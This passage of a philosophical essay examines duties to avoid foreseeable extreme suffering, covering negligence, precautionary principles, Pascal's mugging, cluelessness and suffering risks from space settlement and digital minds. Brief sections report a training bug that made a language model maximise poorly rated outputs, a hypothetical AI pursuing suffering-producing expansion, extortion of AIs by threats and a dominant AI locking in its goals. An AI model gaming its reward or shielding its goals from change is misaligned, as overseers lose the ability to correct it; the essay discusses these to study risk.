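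A ceiling would suit minimal morality quite well. Creators could take ordinary risks, but they couldn't make up for torment that was sure to happen by adding enough happiness elsewhere. Lee-Stronach defends the ceiling by arguing that the moral value of helping people depends partly on whether one wrongs somebody to do it. But totalists reject any ceiling, and people who accept one could disagree about how high it should be.

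### What a careful person would foresee

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares throwing a brick at someone from a high building with throwing it without checking that nobody is below. The careless thrower doesn't want to hit anyone and may well miss, but he still wrongs the people in the street because he should have looked.

In *Negligence*, Simons defines negligence as failing to take a reasonable precaution against a risk of harm. A negligent person either realises that she is creating an unjustified risk or should realise it. Simons suggests that we judge her by imagining a videotape stopped at the moment she decides, and asking whether she should have acted differently given what she could know then. A father who speeds to the emergency room with a child he reasonably believes to be very ill isn't negligent, even if the child turns out to be fine, but a man who speeds to close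 a business deal is negligent even if he hits nobody.

By this standard, the couple who skipped the test can't defend themselves by saying they didn't know. If the test was cheap and safe, they should have taken it. The couple who had read about the rare mutation could have taken no precaution except having no children.

How careful someone should be depends on how bad the harm would be. Simons thinks that imposing a risk generally requires a stronger justification the more probable and serious the risk is. The seriousness of a harm also affects what people may treat as settled. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He may then say he knows it isn't loaded, but if somebody points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse and go back to talking about probabilities. Similarly, an engineer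 might reasonably assume that a new machine feels nothing when deciding only what to call it, but not when he is about to build a billion of them and run them in conditions that would be agonising if he were wrong.

Simons also mentions hindsight bias. People who learn that a risky decision led to harm give a much higher estimate of how risky it was at the time. This bias is a problem for Gloor's imagined court hearing, in which possible people speak as though they already existed. A judge who hears a mind describe years of misery will find it hard to believe that its creator couldn't have foreseen it. The judge can learn from the hearing what the mind would object to, but also needs to know what evidence the creator had.

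Whether a harm is foreseeable can also depend on how many times someone takes the risk. Simons discusses a popular version of the Ford Pinto case, which he warns is largely a myth. In this version, a manufacturer could strengthen the fuel tanks of 12.5 million cars for $11 each to prevent 180 deaths by burning. The chance of such a death in any particular car is 0.0000144, which its owner might sensibly ignore, but the manufacturer can expect 180 deaths. Similarly, someone who creates ten billion minds, each with a one in a million chance of a life of torment, should expect about ten thousand tormented lives, so that harm is foreseeable.

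### Who takes the risk and who gains

A foreseeable risk may still be acceptable, since careful drivers sometimes kill people too. Hansson starts from a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions. The right has to give way sometimes, or anyone could stop everybody else in town from driving. He looks for the conditions under which it gives way by improving a rule step by step:

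1. People may impose a risk if a greater benefit outweighs it, whoever receives the benefit. But then a factory could make its neighbours ill for the sake of customers on the other side of the country.
2. People may impose a risk only if a greater benefit *to the person exposed* outweighs it. This protects the neighbours but would let a pedestrian veto the driving of strangers, which is of no use to her.
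3. People may also expose one another to the same risk if everyone gains from the arrangement. This allows driving, but not exchanges of different risks. For example, one person may live near a factory whose products he doesn't use, but use those of a distant factory that pollutes somebody else's air.
4. The risk must belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. But such a system could still leave all the dangerous jobs to a lower class that is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.
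5. The system must also be equitable.

Hansson offers the last rule as a preliminary proposal. A being created for a life of constant misery gains nothing from any system of risk-taking, so the rule protects it. The rule is less clear about people in the distant future. They will inherit wealth and medicine from people alive today but can't impose risks on people alive today in return, and many of them would not exist under different policies. It is hard to say what alternative a system should be compared with to judge whether it works to their advantage.

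In *The price of precaution and the ethics of risk* (2011), the philosopher Christian Munthe argues, without relying on rights, that creating a risk always has a morally significant downside. Someone who stores explosives unsafely in a block of flats has done something wrong even if nothing explodes, and she needs a good enough reason to outweigh that downside. Munthe adds that precautions also require sacrifices, and that the difficulty is deciding how much sacrifice is proper.

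Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, uses these ideas to ask who decides, who consents and who benefits. An old hermit with no family or friends does nothing very problematic if he risks drowning by swimming in a cold lake for pleasure. It is much worse to endanger somebody else without asking, and even worse if the person who decides also hopes to gain, as when a man risks a stranger's life to make his fortune.

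Consent can't settle most of these cases. Hansson points out that if everyone had to consent to every risk, people would block one another and nobody could heat a house with coal. Asking what people *would* consent to isn't much easier, because reasonable people differ in how much risk they accept. Among Gloor's possible people, one would accept some risk of a bad life for the sake of a good one and another would not, so a creator who needed permission from both could never create anyone.

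### Benefits that relieve nothing

Knutsson thinks it is especially problematic to risk great harm to someone for a pure benefit, meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad. The argument goes back to Seana Shiffrin's paper "Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm" (1999). Shiffrin imagines a rich man who can share his wealth with people on a neighbouring island only by dropping gold bars on them from an aeroplane. One bar breaks a man's arm. The gold is worth millions and he may be glad to have it, but Shiffrin thinks he still has a complaint, because nobody asked him. He would have no complaint if a rescuer had broken his arm while pulling him out of a burning car. On Shiffrin's view, we may hurt someone without their consent to spare them something worse, but not merely to make them better off.

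In Shiffrin's example, the person who is harmed also gets the gold. Knutsson, who also cites later work by Magnusson and Rulli, considers cases in which one person bears the risk and another benefits. Suppose we find a badly injured man who will be in chronic pain unless he gets treatment quickly. We drive him to the hospital faster than usual, which slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. This seems right. Now suppose we drive just as fast to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson thinks this would be unjustifiable, or at least much harder to justify.

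This matters for creating new lives because Knutsson suggests that the supposed benefit of coming to exist with a good life is a pure benefit, in that nobody suffers for lack of it. Someone who fills a planet with happy people, at some risk that others will live in torment, is more like a driver who speeds for pleasure than one who speeds to the hospital.

But the two drives also differ in the size of the benefit, since avoiding decades of chronic pain is a much larger benefit than a slightly more intense pleasure. A totalist can say that this difference explains our reactions, and that we would feel differently if the pleasure were as great as the pain was terrible. Another pair of drivers, from Simons, suggests that neither the size nor the purity of the benefit fully explains our reactions. Amy speeds to get emergency care for her child. Beatrice speeds to a meeting because missing it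 would delay a new health system, which might lead to several deaths. Beatrice's benefit isn't pure, and it may be larger than Amy's. Yet Simons thinks that only Amy seems justified, so our reactions may depend partly on whether a particular person in front of us needs help.

Another difficulty is that people drive to concerts and dinner parties every evening, which puts pedestrians at some risk of severe injury, and hardly anyone objects. Knutsson notes that entertainment often isn't a pure benefit, because it relieves boredom. That's fair, but it makes pure benefits so rare that the argument may apply to little besides creating new people, which is what the totalist disputes. The argument might also count against having any children, since every parent exposes a child to some risk of extreme suffering, and on this view does so for a benefit that relieves nothing. Gloor, by contrast, lets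 people have large families. If minimal morality is to leave room for parents, the purity of a benefit can make a risk harder to justify but can't rule it out, and Knutsson claims no more than that.

### Prospects and victims

When an act carries a risk, contractualists disagree about how to measure the burdens that Scanlon's test compares. Some judge each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky (the *ex ante* test). Others consider the complaint of whoever is actually harmed (the *ex post* test). Johann Frick defended the *ex ante* test in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015). Sophia Reibetanz argued in "Contractualism and Aggregation" (1998) that if we know an act will harm somebody, that person's complaint has full weight even though we can't yet tell who it will be.

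Suppose that a scheme would give each of 1,000,000 people a small gain of 0.2 units of well-being, but would also give each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance of torment, which costs 100 units. Each person's prospects are

0.2 − (0.001 × 100) = +0.1

Everyone can expect to gain from the scheme, so nobody has a complaint under the test of prospects. But if the risks are independent, the scheme will torment about 1,000 people, and the chance that it torments nobody is practically zero. The test of victims compares one victim's burden of 100 with the 0.2 that anyone else would lose if we abandoned the scheme, so the victim can reasonably reject it.

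Extreme outcomes often work differently, because many people suffer together or not at all. A second scheme could have the same gains and the same risk for each person, but with a single event that determines whether nobody suffers (a 99.9% chance) or all million people do (a 0.1% chance).

| | Separate risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of victims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that anyone is tormented | Practically 100% | 0.1% |
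| Each person's prospects | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Test of prospects | Permissible | Permissible |
| Test of victims, at full weight | Wrong (100 against 0.2) | Wrong (100 against 0.2) |
| Test of victims, discounted by the chance that there are any | Wrong (about 100 against 0.2) | Permissible (0.1 against 0.2) |

Shared risk is a serious problem for contractualists. If they don't discount victims' complaints for how unlikely the harm is, they have to forbid nearly everything, including air travel, since planes occasionally crash and kill people on the ground and no traveller's convenience matters as much as a life. If they do discount the complaints, a scheme that could torment a million people at once becomes easier to justify than one that torments people separately, because each victim complains only for herself and a million victims together have no stronger complaint than one. A duty against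 extreme outcomes therefore has to consider how many people would suffer, even though contractualists wanted to avoid adding up burdens across people.

Following the test of prospects can also lead to more deaths. In an example from Hansson, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after fixing the leak. Or he can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he sends in the repairman and ten if he releases the gas. But the repairman's prospects are so much worse than any neighbour's that the test of prospects favours releasing the gas. Hansson says only that the manager could rationally release the gas to avoid treating one person unfairly, not that he must.

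Frick's best case for his test involves a million children who will die of a virus unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine would certainly save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would protect each child completely with a probability of 99.9%, and otherwise fail. Most parents would want the second vaccine for their own child, although about a thousand children would die. But the same reasoning seems to allow doctors to choose a few children by lottery for lethal experiments, if the results would improve every child's chance of survival, as judged before the lottery. Frick answers that each stage of a plan needs its own justification. Once the lottery is over, the doctors can't justify the experiments to the children they have chosen.

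The argument from prospects is weakest for people who don't exist yet. A vaccinated child who dies had a good chance of living, but someone who suffers in a terrible future may never have had such a chance. Knutsson points out that a good future and a terrible one would probably contain different people, so the gamble may have been good only for others. A totalist could return to the veil of ignorance and ask everyone who might exist to choose without knowing which future would come about. But their choice would again depend on how they valued never existing, as it did in the choice between one child and two.

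### Precaution limited to catastrophe

Governments often have to act before they know how likely a danger is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal precautionary principle applies where scientists have good grounds to suspect a danger to human health or the environment but can't yet prove it exists. Authorities may then act against the danger, and often should. The principle has been part of the Rio Declaration and European Union law since 1992, and it covers ordinary hazards as well as disasters.

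Some philosophers have proposed stricter principles for catastrophes, partly because the usual argument for following expected values doesn't work well for them. Hansson explains that if a country keeps choosing the road safety rules with the fewest expected deaths, fewer people actually die, because luck evens out over thousands of accidents. The same argument doesn't apply to nuclear wars, because they can't happen often enough for luck to even out.

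Stephen Gardiner, in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), adapts conditions that Rawls had given for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner thinks people should choose this way if:

- they have no reliable information about the probabilities
- they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees
- the other options could lead to outcomes they find unacceptable
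- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

In "Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities" (2010), a paper on climate change, Henry Shue argues that people should act promptly, without waiting for exact probabilities, if three conditions hold: the possible losses are massive, they are likely enough to take seriously, and the cost of preventing them isn't excessive, given the size of the losses and the other important demands on people's resources. Shue thinks losses are likely enough if people understand well how they would come about and can see the conditions for them building up.

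In *A Climate of Risk* (2017), Lauren Hartzell-Nichols defends a precautionary principle for threats that could severely harm many millions of people. Like Shue, she doesn't require exact probabilities. She adds that a precaution is appropriate only if it doesn't create another threat of catastrophe, so she objects to some proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space.

Gardiner's principle can't bind everyone, because a totalist cares enormously about the gains that a cautious policy might give up and so wouldn't meet his second condition. Shue's conditions suit minimal morality better, since they describe roughly what a careful person would notice. People planning to build factory farms on other planets could hardly deny understanding how such farms make animals suffer, but nobody understands as well what would make a digital mind suffer. On Shue's conditions, the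 duty would therefore be clearer for the animals, although a careful engineer would still have reason to investigate digital minds before creating billions of them.

Shue's limit on costs also prevents precaution from taking over people's lives. *The Black Hole Challenge* (Munthe 2019) observes that existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its whole future, seem to give people virtually unlimited reasons to study and respond to them. People would then have reason to abandon every other project. The duty can't demand that, because it is supposed to be compatible with a life devoted to chess.

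### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Pascal argued that believing in God is rational because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* describes a modern variant called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks Pascal for $100 and promises to repay him an infinite amount tomorrow. If there is any chance that the stranger is telling the truth, Pascal's expected gain is greater than the $100 he hands over. A finite promise can also be enough. If Pascal thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the stranger is honest, the stranger only has to offer more than $100 trillion.

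In Eliezer Yudkowsky's original version from 2007, the stranger instead threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless he gets five dollars. This is the version that matters for minimal morality, because if people have a duty to avoid extreme outcomes when they can do so with little sacrifice, the victim might seem to have to pay.

One response is to treat extremely small probabilities as zero. The Center acknowledges that any line will seem somewhat arbitrary, whether at one in a million or one in a trillion. Technology regulators already draw such lines, and Hansson reports that the usual proposals for ignoring a risk of death range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. Those proposals concern the risk to each individual and wouldn't be sensible for a catastrophe that affects everyone together. A one in a million chance of tormenting ten billion people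 has the same expected number of victims as tormenting ten thousand people for certain. A fixed line would also face the problem with repeated risks that Lee-Stronach describes.

The standard of negligence allows people to refuse Pascal's mugger without setting a fixed probability below which harms can be ignored. His threat gives them no evidence that paying would save anyone. He might kill people only if he gets the money, or a rival with the same powers might be about to demand that they refuse. A careful person therefore has no more reason to expect disaster if she refuses than if she pays. A one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster based on good evidence would be different, but people almost never have evidence that precise.

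Whether suffering risks deserve the same dismissal depends on the evidence for them. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that they are not that improbable. Its main argument is that astronomical suffering could come about in many independent ways, so even if digital minds turned out to be impossible, people could still spread animal farming to other planets or build lasting tyrannies. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be

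1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The result depends heavily on the 1% figure. If each way had a one in a million chance, the total would be about one in 100,000. The ways also aren't fully independent, since several require humanity to survive for a long time and leave the Earth. The Center also argues that cruelty, indifference and nature have already caused mass suffering, and that new technology and larger populations could increase its scale. It admits that nobody can calculate the precise probability. These arguments make suffering risks foreseeable in a way that the mugger's threat isn't, because they start from things that have already happened.

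But some people may have little chance of preventing even a likely disaster. Suppose the chance of astronomical suffering is 5%, and a donation would lower it by one part in a trillion. The donor can't dismiss the danger as fanciful, but the difference she can make is as small as the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. This problem affects a duty to help prevent such suffering much more than a duty not to cause it. A government that decides how to settle other planets could be responsible for a large part of the risk, and it can't excuse itself by pointing out that most people could do little.

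### Effects that nobody can predict

Ordinary acts can also have enormous consequences. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Hitler. The bandit's mercy was one of the causes of the Holocaust, but he couldn't have foreseen it.

William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen use this kind of case to object to moral views on which causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. In "The Paralysis Argument" (2021), they point out that even a drive to the supermarket slightly delays other people, which can change when they conceive children and therefore who is born. Over the centuries, some of these different people will cause terrible harm and others will prevent it. If the driver's reasons against causing harm are stronger than her reasons for producing equal benefits, the harms and benefits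 don't cancel out, and she should apparently do as little as possible. The objection also threatens minimal morality, which consists mostly of duties not to cause harm.

Foreseeability provides an answer, because the driver has no more reason to think that a torturer will be born if she goes out than if she stays at home. No careful person could use that possibility to choose between the two, and no future victim could show that she overlooked something. MacAskill and Mogensen could reply that she knows her drive will almost certainly help to cause many serious harms over a long enough period, even if she can't say which ones. In this respect she resembles the car manufacturer, who also didn't know which drivers would burn. But he could have taken a precaution that would have reduced the number of deaths, and she has none, since staying at home would also affect who is born and what they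 do.

This answer works only when the possible effects balance out because people have no information about them. Hilary Greaves, in "Cluelessness" (2016), distinguishes such cases from those in which people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and don't know how to weigh them. Saving lives in a poor country, for example, might increase or reduce the later population, and either change could be good or bad. Similarly, someone who advocates settling other planets has reasons to think that settlement could help humanity survive, and reasons to think that it could spread suffering on a scale impossible on Earth. She therefore can't ignore these effects as the driver can ignore who will be born because of her trip to the supermarket.

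## How is the duty used to justify work on suffering risks?

A person who can't ignore the chance that space settlement will spread suffering may still wonder what she is supposed to do about it. People who work on suffering risks would like to give her a reason to help that doesn't depend on her views about happiness, and minimal morality could provide one. No published text seems to state the whole argument, but one can put it together from several authors' work:

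1. Some foreseeable futures contain vast numbers of beings with complaints that no fair-minded person could dismiss.
2. On nearly every moral view, it is wrong to bring about such a future.
3. What people do now affects how likely these futures are.
4. Anyone who can easily make a grave wrong less likely has some reason to do so.
5. So everyone who can easily help to prevent these futures has some reason to help.

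The premise about complaints combines the idea of a complaint from Gloor's *Population Ethics Without Axiology* with futures described in the literature on suffering risks. The essay's main text never mentions suffering risks, though the settlers in front of the garden must consider the danger of creating "dystopian subcommunities". The premise about moral views is a stronger version of the claim, often made by advocates, that nearly everyone has an interest in avoiding such futures. The premise that people can change the odds is a standard part of the case for trying to influence the distant future.

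The premise about easy help extends Gloor's remark that people should perhaps help when it is easy and they are better placed to do so than others. The argument fails without some premise of this kind, because a person can agree that starting fires is wrong without thinking she has to join the fire brigade.

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023) connects minimal morality directly to suffering risks. DiGiovanni lists moral views that support working on these risks, such as those that give suffering special priority or include the procreation asymmetry. He adds that someone could take no position on the value of lives or populations and still accept "a responsibility to avoid foreseeable risks of extremely bad outcomes for other beings", and he refers readers to Gloor's concept of minimal morality. He thanks Gloor for comments on the guide, but that doesn't show Gloor endorsed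 this claim.

DiGiovanni's duty seems slightly stricter than Gloor's. He applies it to beings "who are not directly compensated by upsides". A patient who endures a painful operation is compensated by getting her health back, but a tormented mind gets nothing from the happiness of strangers. Gloor's exception clause might excuse a totalist who had created both the mind and the strangers, while DiGiovanni includes no such exception.

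He also draws a stronger conclusion than the duty supports. He says that any of the views he has listed would recommend focusing on preventing lives dominated by suffering. That is true of views that give suffering priority, but people can have a duty to avoid something without having to focus on it, as with the duty not to murder.

### What the rival views agree on

Advocates appealed to common ground before Gloor wrote his essay. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) addressed researchers who worried that an AI much more capable than humans might wipe out humanity. They wanted these readers to take just as seriously the possibility that people or other minds would survive in terrible conditions. They cited an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a hundred of those minds suffered severely, there would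 be 10²³ victims, more than ten trillion for every person alive today.

Sotala and Gloor call preventing such outcomes the common interest of many value systems, and they argue this for each system in turn. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally, would prefer a universe without the suffering. Defenders of rights would object that the victims had a right to decent treatment, or that minds in agony with no way out have lost any meaningful autonomy. People who value human flourishing can see that such minds aren't flourishing. Prioritarians, who think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, would help the victims first.

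But not all of these people would refuse to create the suffering. Sotala and Gloor distinguish three outcomes and describe how a classical utilitarian would regard each of them:

| Outcome | What it contains | Classical utilitarian's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | At some time, a fraction of the population suffers more than everyone in Earth's history together | Avoid, but possibly accept |
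| Net suffering | At some time, people with mostly miserable lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones | Avoid, but possibly accept |
| Pan-generational net suffering | Among all the people who will ever live, those with mostly miserable lives are the majority | Avoid under all circumstances |

A classical utilitarian might accept astronomical suffering in exchange for even more happiness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling space. At that rate, a week spent designing robots that don't suffer would mean losing about 6 × 10¹⁹ lives. Sotala and Gloor point out that a superintelligent AI with classical utilitarian goals, if it took the estimate literally, might send out robots that suffer, because those would be ready sooner.

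The second premise, that bringing about such a future is wrong on nearly every view, is most secure when miserable lives outnumber happy ones across all of history. If the future is mostly happy, the rival views agree only that it would be better without the suffering. Sotala and Gloor say they haven't surveyed the intuitions that count against giving suffering priority, because they only want to show that many people would consider these risks important.

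Max Daniel spoke to a different audience in the same year. In a talk to effective altruists in Boston, which appears online as the Foundational Research Institute's *S-risks*, he said that all plausible value systems regard suffering as undesirable, other things being equal. But he also warned his listeners against an argument he considered flawed:

- The best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks.
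- Suffering risks are the worst risks.
- So the best thing to do is to prevent suffering risks.

Suffering risks are the worst risks in the sense that they would affect the most individuals in the worst way. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible also has to ask how likely they are, whether anyone can reduce them, and how many people are already trying. Daniel argued that they weren't much less likely than human extinction caused by AI, that some AI safety research already reduced them, and that hardly anyone worked on them specifically. He didn't expect to persuade everyone in the room to prioritize them, and thought some would realistically keep working on extinction instead.

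The Center for Reducing Suffering has since tried to reach more people. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, writes partly for those who work on other problems. He repeats a comparison of the future to a lottery in which some tickets are terrible. Preventing extinction is like buying more tickets, while reducing suffering risks improves the tickets people already hold. He thinks virtually everyone can agree that this improvement is valuable, all else being equal, and he rules out extinction as a way to achieve it. People who disagree about what a good future would be can still work together against problems such as fanaticism, escalating conflicts and indifference to animals, each of which could contribute to several disasters.

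The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Many Roads Lead to Prioritizing Suffering Reduction* is about suffering in general and makes a stronger claim. It argues to readers who aren't consequentialists that the Golden Rule, Kant, Rawls, Scanlon, human rights and the virtue of compassion all lead to prioritizing the reduction of suffering. Most of these arguments show less than that. For example, Kant held that nobody could consistently want everyone to ignore people in distress, since she would then have no help when she needed it. So she must sometimes help others, but Kant left people considerable freedom to decide when and how much. The technician in Scanlon's example can demand that his colleagues interrupt the World Cup broadcast to free him, but he can't demand that they devote their careers to the safety of transmitter rooms.

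This work makes a good case that people with very different moral views would all prefer a future without the suffering if they had to give up nothing for it. But the argument from minimal morality works only if people also think they *owe* it to the victims not to create them. A classical utilitarian who wants to settle space quickly has the preference but doesn't accept that duty.

### How such futures could come about

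DiGiovanni uses a classification by Tobias Baumann, who also writes on suffering risks, to describe three ways in which astronomical suffering could arise.

Such a disaster could be a side effect of a large project. An interstellar civilisation might need an enormous amount of computing, and might get it from digital minds that suffer while they work. DiGiovanni compares this to slavery, in which the owners mostly wanted labour and didn't care what it did to the people who provided it. This kind of disaster is unlikely if it turns out to be very easy for engineers to design minds that work well without suffering.

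Someone could also cause the suffering deliberately. DiGiovanni's example is a dictator who inflicts wildly disproportionate punishments, perhaps to display his power, and whose rule becomes permanent with the help of advanced technology. The person responsible does not have to enjoy cruelty. Daniel describes an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a technician wants an uploaded human mind to run a household. He has nothing against her, but when she refuses, he tries to make her obey by speeding up her experience of time, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

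The suffering could also be natural. Animals may exist on other planets, and they may go hungry and fall ill as animals do on Earth, with nobody able and willing to help them.

Complaints don't fit natural suffering very well, because nobody created wild animals. At most, minimal morality could require people to help them if that ever became easy. But if human settlers stocked an empty planet with wildlife, the animals' hunger and disease would be a side effect of the settlers' project, and the animals would have a complaint against them. The argument from minimal morality therefore applies much better to suffering that people or their machines cause than to suffering they did not cause.

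### What people propose to do

The most obvious way to prevent side effects is to make sure that powerful AI systems do what people want, which researchers call alignment. Sotala and Gloor recommend this work because most people don't want astronomical suffering. DiGiovanni doubts that more alignment work would reliably help. People might not care about digital minds, so an AI that did what they wanted might not protect those minds, and a tyrant could use an obedient AI as easily as anyone else could.

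He also worries about near misses. An AI indifferent to suffering has no reason to seek it out, but an AI that tracks suffering in order to prevent it could do terrible things because of a small mistake. OpenAI had a harmless accident of this kind when it tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly. Because of a bug, the model learned to produce as many of them as possible.

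Sotala and Gloor discuss precautions against such mistakes. One, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is never to give an AI a complete description of human values. If someone then reversed its goals by accident, it wouldn't have the information to work out what people would find worse than death. Another is to give the AI a simple fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety check. But the fallback shouldn't be to reduce suffering, because other AIs could then extort it by threatening to create suffering.

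Threats like these are a main concern of research on cooperation between AI systems, which aims to prevent deliberate harm. One proposal is to train an AI to care about a harmless substitute as much as about what it actually protects. An opponent trying to coerce the AI could then threaten the substitute, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. More ordinary proposals include political institutions that keep sadistic people out of power and better security at AI companies.

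To reduce natural suffering, DiGiovanni suggests making future people more willing to help wild animals on other planets if they have already settled space. He doesn't suggest encouraging space settlement, because settlers could also create new suffering. Even promoting concern for animals and digital minds could backfire, because people who come to value such beings may want to create more of them, and some of those would have miserable lives.

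Much of the work so far has therefore been research. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essay contest* calls reducing suffering risks the organisation's top priority and asks for essays on how to govern space.

### Does anyone know what would help?

The argument's third premise, that present choices affect the odds, isn't quite enough, because almost any present choice may affect the distant future. People can have a duty to help only if they can also tell which choices make things better, and experts disagree even about whether alignment does.

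DiGiovanni's main answer to this problem in his guide is to look for states of the world that would last a very long time once they began. The first AI able to defeat its rivals and protect its own goals from change might bring about such a state. Someone who influenced its goals wouldn't need to predict a thousand years of politics, because those goals would remain the same. Alternatively, people can leave the decisions to later generations, who will know more, and try to ensure that they are willing and able to prevent disasters.

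DiGiovanni has since expressed much stronger doubts. Vinding's *Compassionate Purpose* quotes him as writing in 2025 that if his arguments about unpredictable effects are right, "our reason to work on EA [effective altruism] causes is undermined". Vinding remains sceptical of those arguments, and argues in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* that even if they are right, people could still try to reduce suffering as a matter of virtue. That seems a good reason to be compassionate, but a weaker one to work on suffering risks, because a compassionate person who had no idea how to prevent suffering in the distant future would probably turn to suffering she could see.

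The problem is less serious for a duty not to cause harm. A company can know that it shouldn't run a billion minds in agony without predicting the next thousand years. How much the duty requires of someone therefore depends a great deal on her part in causing the harm.

### Creators, contributors and bystanders

Suppose the company has good reason to expect that its billion digital workers will suffer. If it creates them, they will have a complaint against the company in particular. It can avoid this by not creating them, and losing a product is a small burden compared with a billion miserable lives. The company also cannot make up for creating them by paying to prevent two billion miserable lives elsewhere, because the payment would not help the workers and the company could have made it without creating them. The duty is therefore strict for creators, unless Gloor's exception clause excuses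 them.

An engineer who designs chips for the company contributes less directly to the harm. She might say that her contribution makes no difference, because the company could easily replace her. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* challenges excuses of this kind with an example in which a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause severe pain, and Parfit thought that each of them acts wrongly.

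But the torturers know exactly what they are doing together, whereas the engineer may believe there is only a one in a thousand chance that anyone will misuse her chips, and most of the chips may go to hospitals. Still, if that misuse would torment ten billion minds, the expected number of victims is ten million. Reliably reducing the risk by one part in ten thousand would spare a thousand of them, which would be well worth losing a job. But she can rarely be sure of reducing it, because if she resigns, the company may hire someone who asks fewer questions.

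Her duty is therefore weaker than the company's and mostly concerns acts whose effects are easier to judge. She should find out what the chips are for, press for tests and safeguards, and refuse to work on anything she can see is likely to create miserable minds. The duty becomes stricter as a person's influence and knowledge increase, so a chief engineer who can halt the project has almost as strict a duty as the company. Similarly, a legislator who votes on the rules for settling other planets bears more responsibility than someone who builds a part for one of the rockets.

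Most people are bystanders, such as a retired teacher with no connection to AI or spaceflight. She resembles the passer-by in Singer's case, but her situation is much less clear. The passer-by can see the child, knows that pulling him out will save him, and has nothing more to do afterwards. Ajantaival observes that the goal of reducing suffering risks is abstract and endless, that people can only change the probabilities slightly, and that they may do harm if they get it wrong. He is explaining why the goal fails to motivate people, but the same features limit what a decent person owes. An endless task can take over someone's life even if every step is easy, so an undemanding duty has to limit the total sacrifice as well as the sacrifice at each step.

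The teacher might have to support a sensible law when asked, and perhaps give a little money. But she can say that other people are better placed to help, or that she already does her share by giving to a malaria charity, since children with malaria also have a claim on easy help. Gloor's indirect case for protecting future generations suggests another reason for her to help, because the same reasoning implies that she owes some consideration to people who care deeply about preventing astronomical suffering. She at least shouldn't obstruct their work without good reason.

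### Artificial minds

Companies that build AI systems may already be in the creator's position, but they don't know whether their systems can feel anything. Daniel pointed out that the first artificial minds able to suffer might be "voiceless", meaning unable to communicate in written language, and that people might make huge numbers of them suffer without noticing. Chatbots, by contrast, can write fluently about pain whether or not they feel any, because they learned from human writing.

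In "Artificial Suffering" (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He thinks people should stop this research before it causes suffering. He also proposed a research programme to refine the ban as people learned more, so that it could end sooner or last longer.

The moratorium would forbid more than minimal morality does, since it would also prevent people from creating conscious minds that were content. Metzinger can reply that nobody yet knows how to create contented minds without risking creating ones that suffer. The moratorium would also forbid too little in one respect, because a company that never investigates whether its systems can suffer doesn't *knowingly* risk creating consciousness. By the standard of negligence, the company should have investigated.

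The philosopher Jonathan Birch's proposal in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) is closer to minimal morality. He says that people should at least avoid causing gratuitous suffering, whether intentionally or through recklessness or negligence, and he hopes that people with very different ethical and religious beliefs can accept this. He counts suffering as gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if people haven't taken proportionate precautions. If the evidence suggests a realistic possibility that a being can feel, he thinks it is negligent to put that being at risk without considering what precautions would be proportionate. He proposes that citizens' panels help decide what is proportionate, and that rules for AI anticipate risks beyond those from existing systems because the technology changes so quickly.

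Unlike Gloor's complaints, Birch's duty is something creators can use to decide what to do while the science is unsettled. But it has the same weakness as Gloor's exception clause, because people can disagree about which activities are defensible.

In 2025, Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas published principles for organisations whose research might produce conscious AI. Under these principles, an organisation could develop such systems only if doing so helped people understand consciousness or prevent mistreatment, and only with effective safeguards against suffering. More than a hundred people signed an open letter supporting the principles.

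In the same year, the AI company Anthropic began a research programme on the possible welfare of its models. It let some versions of its chatbot Claude end conversations with persistently abusive users, as an easy precaution in case the models have interests. It also promised to keep the files of publicly released models after retiring them. In January 2026, it published a constitution for Claude that treats the model's moral status as a serious open question.

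These measures are voluntary and easy for the company, so they look more like help from a bystander than a creator's strict duty. If the models can't suffer, these measures are enough. But if there is a serious chance that the models can, letting them leave abusive conversations would address only a small part of the possible harm, and the company would also have to consider how it trains them and whether it should build them at all.

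Other proposals avoid the question of whether AI systems can suffer. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in 2025 that companies should build AI that doesn't seem conscious. A bill introduced in Ohio that year would declare AI systems nonsentient by law. Neither proposal would help an AI that suffered without showing it.

### Careers and budgets

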